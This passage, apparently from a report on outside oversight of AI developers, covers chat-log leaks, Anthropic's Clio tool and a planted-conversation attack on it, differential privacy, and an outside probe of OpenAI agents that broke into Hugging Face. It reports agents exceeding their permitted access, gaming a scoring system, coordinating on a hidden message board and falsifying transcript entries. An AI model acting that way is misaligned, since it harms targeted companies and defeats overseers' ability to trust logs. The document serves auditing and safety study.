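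Anyone could query DeepSeek's database by typing commands into a web page. One table held over a million log entries, the oldest from January 6, 2025. They included the text of users' chats, details of the company's internal systems, and API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service. The researchers only looked at what the database contained, but they believe an attacker could have taken full control of it and, depending on its settings, copied passwords and files from the server.

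Restricting a reading to administrators or lowering its resolution does not help if the system never checks who is connecting. DeepSeek also kept chats and keys in the same table as routine records, so one mistake exposed them all. Wiz alerted the company, which promptly secured the database. Wiz did not report whether anyone else had found it first. Since nobody had to log in, DeepSeek's own records could probably show no more than visitors' internet addresses.

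### A leak through a supplier

OpenAI sent Mixpanel, an analytics company, data about visitors to its developer website. In November 2025, hackers used a phishing text message to get into Mixpanel's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025).

The attackers who breached Mixpanel exported names, email addresses, approximate locations, account IDs and browser details, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). They got no chats, passwords or API keys, and nobody broke into OpenAI's own systems. The leak was much less serious than DeepSeek's because Mixpanel held much less sensitive data. Even so, OpenAI warned users that criminals could use the data to write convincing phishing emails.

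Mixpanel detected the attack on November 8 but did not give OpenAI the affected data until November 25, and OpenAI needed that data to work out whom to warn. OpenAI has since stopped using Mixpanel and is reviewing its other suppliers. An auditor who receives copies of logs adds the same kind of risk, as METR's security incidents in 2026 showed.

### Why safety teams want the logs

A company could avoid such leaks by deleting conversations immediately, but some misuse is visible only across many conversations. *Clio*, a paper by Anthropic researchers (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), describes a large group of accounts that all asked the company's AI model, Claude, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them.

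Logs also show whether safeguards work in practice. Anthropic uses classifiers to flag harmful conversations. To check them, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where its ratings differed from the flags. The classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged only 60% of conversations. An outside auditor would want to make the same comparison.

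Some customers have zero-retention terms, under which the developer keeps little or nothing of their prompts and answers. These terms suit a law firm or hospital, because a breach can't expose data that was never stored. The developer could still run a classifier while handling each request, but nobody could go back later to find what the classifier missed. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements from their analysis, including their safety investigations. An auditor who relies on logs should therefore ask how much of a service's use falls under such terms. Some laws require companies to keep certain logs for a minimum period.

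### How Clio summarizes conversations

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then groups the conversations into clusters.
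3. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private information.
5. Claude rates each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that reveal too much.

For example, a person in a public dataset asked how to make a father character for the game Minecraft. Clio put the conversation in a cluster titled "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design". An analyst would see that title and the size of the cluster. Anthropic says Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations when they use it for this kind of research. Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

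Tamkin and colleagues tested both accuracy and privacy:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorting 19,476 invented conversations into 20 ordinary topics | 94% correct |
| Sorting 19,488 invented conversations into 18 harmful topics | 84% correct |
| Staff review of 200 summaries of real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Private information in 5,000 raw conversations | About 10% of conversations |
| Private information after the first step | About 1.5% of summaries |
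| Private information in the final descriptions | None found |

Random guessing would have sorted about 5% of the ordinary conversations correctly, so 94% is impressive. But each topic had about a thousand conversations on average, so the test doesn't show how well Clio handles rare topics. Claude wrote the invented conversations, which may have made them easier for it to sort. An AI model also did the privacy ratings, though it was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

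### Can someone break the protection?

No one tried to defeat the system in those privacy tests. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA*. By planting conversations among invented medical chats, they recovered the patient's disease from some of those chats. Clio's layers can fail together because most of them depend on an AI model following its instructions, and a planted conversation can contain its own instructions. Fewer chats were vulnerable in larger datasets, but a few still were in a dataset of 100,000.

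Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Before publishing results from three outside studies in August 2026, it also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, and could not identify any users. But they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

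The Imperial team worked from finished results, so it could not have planted conversations. Anthropic considers planting impractical because an attacker would not know the research question or the dates in advance, and most planted conversations would never enter the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details beforehand. Anthropic's argument is persuasive while few people know about a study, but it weakens as more outsiders help design studies.

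### Privacy by calculation

Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. For any possible result,

probability with the conversation ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × probability without it + δ

and the same holds with the two swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, including your conversation can make any result at most 4% more likely. If ε is 4, it could make a result 55 times more likely.

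*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, applies this idea to chat logs. Its method resembles Clio but adds random noise when choosing cluster centers, counting the conversations in each cluster, and counting keywords. Each conversation can contribute only a few keywords, all from a fixed list. A language model then writes each cluster's description from the most common keywords alone. Instructions hidden in a conversation can't reach that model, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on its behavior.

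The noise makes the results less useful. At the loosest setting, Urania captured 72% of the topics that a similar method without the privacy guarantee found, and produced about 3,700 clusters. At the strictest, it captured 8% and produced about 300. Even at the strictest setting, the total ε was at least 4.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) groups conversations by keywords instead of clustering embeddings. A language model picks keywords from each conversation, and the system counts them, adds noise and discards any with a low score. The model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords, assigns conversations to them, and repeats the process within each topic. Cohen and colleagues found that Calliope did better than Urania overall, especially at strict settings.

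To see the effect on rare keywords, suppose each conversation contributes one keyword and ε is 1. The noise is then a random whole number from −15 to 15, and its probability falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each step away from zero. The system keeps a keyword only if its count plus the noise is above 15.

- A keyword from one conversation survives only if the noise is exactly 15, which happens about once in seven million times.
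- A keyword from 16 conversations survives 73% of the time.
- A keyword from 31 or more always survives.

Google has already used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images, with a total ε of at most 0.04 (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*). Random sampling probably helped keep ε low, since a conversation that is unlikely to be in the sample can't affect the results much. The researchers also dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

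That guarantee protects one conversation, but many people have more than one. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, the limit on ε rises to 50 × 0.04 = 2, so their conversations together could make a result up to 7.4 times more likely. The method in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) caps each user's total contribution so that the guarantee can cover everything they wrote. But the analyst must list the topics before looking at the protected data, so the method is poorly suited to discovering new kinds of misuse. Razeghi tested it on consumer complaints and reviews, not chat logs.

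### What a minimum group size hides

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a month. An analyst takes a random sample of 1 million and sees only clusters with at least 50 conversations.

| Conversations about a topic | Expected number in the sample | Can the topic form its own cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | No |
| 40 | 4 | No |
| 400 | 40 | Rarely |
| 1,000 | 100 | Yes, if enough accounts took part |

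A topic needs about 500 conversations to have an even chance of reaching the minimum. A spam network could easily produce that many, but someone who wants help making a biological weapon may need only one.

The dangerous conversation might still be in the sample, inside a larger cluster. If it is one of 500 conversations about microbiology, and Claude reads 50 of their summaries to write the cluster's description, there is a 10% chance that Claude reads the summary of the dangerous one. Even then, Claude's task is to describe what the conversations have in common. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

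Differentially private results can't reliably reveal that any one conversation took place. Better engineering can't change this, because the guarantee requires the results to look almost the same with or without that conversation.

For safety investigations, Anthropic's staff turn off Clio's minimum cluster sizes and final privacy check, and they can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorized staff can see these results. An outsider who gets the ordinary version, with those protections on, can't check whether the safety team is missing rare cases.

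Letting an auditor read conversations at random would not help much. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, an auditor who reads 1,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing one. A classifier that scores every conversation is a much better way to find them. An auditor could test the classifier by sending the service harmful test requests and counting how many it flags, which reveals nothing about real users. The company could also report how many conversations received the highest score each month, which would reveal very little about any individual.

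### What outside researchers could see

In spring 2026, Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each use the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The teams chose their own questions but saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and anything that might help people break its rules.

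Anthropic shared most of the misuse that the studies uncovered and passed the findings to its safety team. It withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories in each study. Withholding the descriptions makes sense for data that anyone can download, but an auditor of those safeguards would need them. Anthropic could share them with an auditor in confidence.

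Mistakes were hard to catch because the researchers couldn't read the conversations. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong, so the results will exaggerate how often problems occur. Anthropic's own teams refine their questions over several weeks. The outside teams practiced on WildChat, a public dataset, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled Claude.

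The samples also left out business customers, whose use may be quite different. An auditor who needs a reliable rate of harmful conversations would have to compare at least some of Claude's answers with the original text, or have someone independent do it on Anthropic's premises.

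## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read raw transcripts of its AI agents, after some of those agents had broken into another company's systems. The outside teams that studied Claude conversations, by contrast, saw only categories and percentages. The researchers found by sampling that OpenAI's first set of transcripts missed most of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a set that covered a bit over 90% of it, enough for a detailed account of one week. But OpenAI had set the dates and agreed to only seven questions, so the researchers couldn't investigate how training had produced the behavior or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

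### The incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, powered about 95% of the agents involved. Between July 11 and 13, agents in the test broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, and it told the public on July 21.

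### What OpenAI allowed

On July 28, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
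3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they write down, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behavior?

METR's proposal had included questions much like the first six. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and both sides' reports answer yes to it. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents given impossible tasks tend to look for ways to cheat.

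The agreement excluded everything else, including the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. It covered June 26 to July 13, dates that OpenAI chose, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal services and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, related behavior began in May, and agents were still breaking into its systems on July 19. OpenAI also reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The alert fell within the agreed dates, but the agreed questions didn't cover OpenAI's response.

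The researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They spent six days there in total, staying until ten each night. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't prompt the internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it. The team spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

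Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The team's private report had over 100, and the public version paraphrases many of the rest. The paraphrasing makes the public report harder to check, because the agents wrote in a private shorthand and the researchers were sometimes unsure what a passage meant. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained the research model.

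OpenAI and the researchers tried to agree on wording to mark where OpenAI had removed material. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers have to take the researchers' word for this, but that is better than having unmarked redactions.

### The first set of transcripts

The agents had been communicating through an unauthorized message board on one of OpenAI's internal services, so the team had both the transcripts of individual agents and a copy of the board. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After piecing these together, the researchers had more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

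| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | The main kinds of message, but not how sophisticated the cooperation was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Who wrote and read most messages, and the order of events |

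OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the flaws that the agents exploited. This is a sensible way to find agents that took part in the attack, but it means that almost any agent in the set will look like an attacker. An auditor therefore can't use the set to estimate what share of all the agents joined the attack, or to find out what the others were doing.

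To see how much was missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could match only three of those to an author. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and matched six.

With only 15 messages, even a result of three is compatible with true coverage from about 7% to 45%. OpenAI therefore repeated the test with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 clearly concerned the attack. It identified who had written 25% of the messages and estimated true coverage at roughly 30%, because the search had probably missed some matches.

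The test seems to have influenced what OpenAI provided. On August 3, the team had asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if the report described what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying that collecting everything would take much longer. On August 12, it sent the team its estimate of 30% and invited them back to study a fuller set of data.

### What the second set changed

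The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI selected every ExploitGym run between July 7 and 13 whose transcript contained the message board's address. An outsider can understand this rule and see that it leaves out agents that never touched the board, which were most of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. About 180 of the transcripts were already in the first set, so the total is about 1,300.

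The team could now determine that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Because the researchers knew who had written and read most messages, they could also follow a plan from the agent that proposed it to the agents that carried it out. This corrected some basic misunderstandings. For example, the team had thought that PHASEONE, a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others. Cotra told The Indian Express that the researchers learned of the complex way the agents organized themselves only on their last day in the offices.

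The investigation also changed the accepted explanation of the attack. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the expected answers within hours of finding one another. But the agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Platformer acknowledges in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that it had repeated the earlier explanation. A company that thinks its agents want the answers may respond by locking the answers away, which would have done little to prevent this attack.

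### Testing a log against a second log

For the final set, the team repeated its test on 100 random messages from July 7 to 13, leaving out files. An AI agent searched all the transcripts for the exact action that wrote each message, and tried other methods when the first search failed.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the author but not the action | 6 |
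| Found neither | 1 |

In most of the six cases, the action fell in a missing part of the transcript, either because the record ended early or because the agent's virtual machine had restarted and wiped recent entries. The team concluded that agents in the dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of what those agents did on the board. A separate estimate, based on how long the restarts lasted, suggested that the restarts had erased 3–4% of the activity.

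The size of the sample limits how precise these figures can be. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.93 × 0.07 / 100) ≈ 0.026

so the true share is probably within about five percentage points of 93%, or between 88% and 98%. A sample of 1,000 would have narrowed this to between one and two points either way.

Coverage of this kind is enough for statements about what most agents did. Suppose the transcripts contain 93% of all activity, and 60% of the activity in them concerned the attack. The true share would be 56% if none of the missing activity concerned the attack and 63% if all of it did, so the attack would account for most of the activity in either case.

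Claims that something never happened are much weaker. The team found between three and six agents that briefly considered warning a human, and none that did so. This is good evidence that warnings were very rare, but the missing 7% of messages, more than 4,000 in all, could include one. Most of the gaps fall at the ends of runs and around restarts, so an agent's last actions are more likely to be missing than its first.

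The test also covers only one message board, though the agents communicated in other ways, including through outside websites. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages sent through the internal service. The team found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. If 95% is right and the transcripts cover 93% of the board, the transcripts account for about 88% of those messages.

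A tracing test can expose missing transcripts because two systems recorded the same events. If someone had removed an agent's transcript but left its messages, those messages could not have been traced to an author. The test exposed gaps in the first set, where most of the sampled messages about the attack had no identifiable author. It would not reveal agents missing from both records, both of which came from OpenAI. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign of redaction.

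An auditor with more access could compare the number of transcripts with the number of agents OpenAI launched, according to its job schedules. This comparison would be relevant to the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe, and it would include agents that never used the board.

### Missing times

Each transcript gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. An investigator needs them to establish which agent had an idea first and which ones copied it.

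The researchers estimated when steps happened from the clock times an agent happened to see, for example in a website's reply. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 of its transcript and 15:00 at step 160, the method would put step 130 at 14:30. This assumes that all the steps took equally long.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from the others. Over about 139,000 cases, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and an estimate is easy when another known time is close by. Where known times were sparse, errors could reach hours, and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. The known times were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates to within a few minutes.

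### AI agents as readers

Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts had only one million tokens (words or word fragments), together they would contain nearly a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them. The researchers had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers ran 12 sweeps over the full dataset, each looking for one kind of behavior, such as attacks on Hugging Face or attempts to deceive humans. The model read every part of every transcript, listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then studied the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote up its findings. The researchers read extracts from the transcripts and checked what they could. Their agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and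 on the final visit the team had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the sweeps. By then, lack of reading time limited them more than lack of access to data.

Some of the AI analysis was wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. When the team asked a second agent to review the case, that agent suggested the first might have made the act sound too serious. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous".

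GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They thought a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the team could not have done the work in six days without AI.

A better check would be to have another developer's model repeat the sweeps, although OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model read its logs or run an openly available one on its own machines. The auditor could also plant invented incidents in copies of the transcripts and count how many the AI finds. Without that detection rate, the 93% coverage is weak evidence of how many rare events the team would have caught. If the AI recognized 70% of the serious incidents it read, the chance of catching any given incident would be about 0.93 × 0.70,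 or 65%.

### Altered records

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, so an auditor has to test a log's integrity as well as its completeness. All the cases the team found were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report makes this clear.

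An auditor could look for false entries by comparing a transcript with a record that the agents can't reach, such as a log of network traffic kept on separate equipment. If the transcript shows a large download and the network log doesn't, one of them is wrong. The copy of the message board had no such safeguard. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The team thinks agents are unlikely to have changed the board much but can't rule it out.

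### Compared with METR's proposal

According to The Decoder's summary, METR's July proposal had two parts. The first was to establish how the agents misbehaved, why, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second was to examine the causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, and whether the company's planned remedies would work. METR wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth.

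| What METR's proposal called for | What the team got |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts or environments | A bit over 90% of one week's activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Classifiers run over the training data | Nothing, since the causes in training were out of scope |
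| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days with the data, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

The August investigation came close to what the proposal called for on transcripts and interviews, but covered almost nothing about causes. METR had allowed for narrower first inquiries, suggesting that they could give the public basic facts sooner. Neither OpenAI's report nor the team's mentions a second, broader outside inquiry into the causes.

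OpenAI studied the causes itself and reports that unauthorized probing of its systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. It also reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. These claims matter a good deal for judging whether something similar will happen again, but the outside team could not check any of them. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming the claims was out of scope.

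### Objections and replies

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, objected in The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and perhaps not the most important part. He considers the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure a better guide to how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. OpenAI's report covers the whole period from May to July, but in less depth. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omits the exact prompt the agents received and contains almost no technical evidence, unlike Hugging Face's published account.

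Others question whether a company should control an inquiry into its own conduct. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect. Her comparison is a good answer to the argument that outsiders can't see a model's training at all, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have let the researchers publish everything, since inspectors can examine confidential material without making it public.

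Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's longer-term arrangements with outside assessors, announced in November. It also calls the August investigation incomplete, citing its reliance on AI and Greenblatt's remark that the analysis agents were often wrong or overconfident.

The researchers had made most of these points themselves. The terms allowed them to describe the excluded questions, the missing data and the unreliable AI analysis, and their report does so at length. They thanked OpenAI for sharing raw reasoning and for inviting them back when the first data proved inadequate, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". An OpenAI spokesperson called it an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

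The researchers' dependence on OpenAI's goodwill is a harder problem. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The published report still includes findings that are awkward for OpenAI, including the poor coverage of the first dataset and the falsified entries, but a reader can't tell what a team with a legal right of access would have written differently.

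According to Platformer, no US law required OpenAI to publish so much detail. OpenAI also invited the researchers voluntarily. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the incident was unprecedented, because companies don't have to report such events. He wants reporting to be mandatory and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

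## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident worked under an agreement that covered only that inquiry. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced standing arrangements with outside evaluators. The main evaluators can publish without the company's approval, but the company can require them to remove some material first. In March 2026, METR found that such redactions had made little difference to its conclusions about one Anthropic report. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Evaluators also create a security risk, and METR had two security incidents in 2026.

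### The dispute over publication

On October 13, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried that the findings would reveal trade secrets. Two days later, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* added that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. Another person said the two sides kept clashing because what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

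Suppose a company finds a training method that makes its models much better at long tasks. An evaluator who wants to warn that the next model may be more dangerous would cite the method's results, and a competitor reading the warning would learn that the method works.

METR published its own proposal on October 14, calling for developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access.

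### What Anthropic allows

Anthropic set out its terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend). The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information, or details of model architecture.

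METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted information.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as examples of the categories Anthropic can redact. These are almost the same as the things METR already isn't allowed to see, so if there are no other categories, Anthropic should rarely need to redact anything.

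METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Anything, subject to redactions they can criticize in public |
| Third, METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff see | Much the same as the second tier |

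SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has a better reason to insist on approval for this chapter than for others, since a careless sentence might help someone make a weapon. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

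Infobae lists four conditions that Anthropic says an evaluator of the most advanced models should meet. The evaluator should have the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model was only pretending to behave well. It should also be financially and operationally independent of the company, have enough access to study how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work, and be free to publish without prior restrictions. By this standard, Anthropic's first-tier evaluators do not yet have the freedom that a full evaluation requires.

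Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, but the comparison is only partly right. Examiners get their access from the law, so a bank can't choose them or send them away, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR has no such powers. However, US bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, while METR can publish its own.

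### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI says outside organizations have tested its models before release since GPT-4. Before GPT-5's release, for example, they tested how long it could work alone and how well it could deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Most of this work examined a finished or nearly finished model, not the company that built it.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced broader agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR, the agreements cover Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study what happens inside AI models.

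| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad, with listed exclusions | Whatever each assessor's agreed scope covers |
| Publication | METR decides, and Anthropic can't veto | The assessors publish independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information |
| Timing | No prior approval needed | OpenAI can request a delay |

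OpenAI's right to redact looks much wider, because most of what an evaluator learns inside a company is confidential. How a company uses such a right also matters. OpenAI had a similarly broad right in August, but according to the researchers, its unmarked redactions removed nothing important.

An agreed scope can prevent an evaluator from following up a problem found outside it, as happened in August with OpenAI's safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict them when the evaluator finds something worrying. In return, the developer can specify the security measures it wants. The paper also recommends that the agreement cover conflicts of interest, information handling, and legal protection for evaluators.

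Delays matter because companies replace their models quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. At that pace, a report on the July model published three months late would appear when two newer models already existed.

### How METR judges redactions

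METR has published four criteria for judging the redactions a company makes in its own risk reports. It first used them in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and explains them in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gives in public.
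- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redacted passage matters to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The 2026 review concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly act in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Anthropic said it removed four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR thought Anthropic should also have cited operational security.

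METR concluded that publishing the five redacted passages would have hurt Anthropic somewhat without helping the public much, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

The criteria cover only text that a company writes and then removes. Readers can see where text was redacted, but they can't tell when a company never included something. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the public report. Some of the answers changed METR's ratings. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error) for signs that they rewarded seeking power. Further details about the scan led METR to downgrade a concern from significant to minor, even though it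 learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments.

In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that one of its tests of the model's ability to sabotage work unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the report's other experiments.

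The same gap appears in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May. The section of Anthropic's report under review had no marked redactions for METR to judge. METR still relied partly on non-public evidence, including the five passages from the earlier report, so a report with no redactions can be less open than one with several.

### Two reviews that depended on hidden evidence

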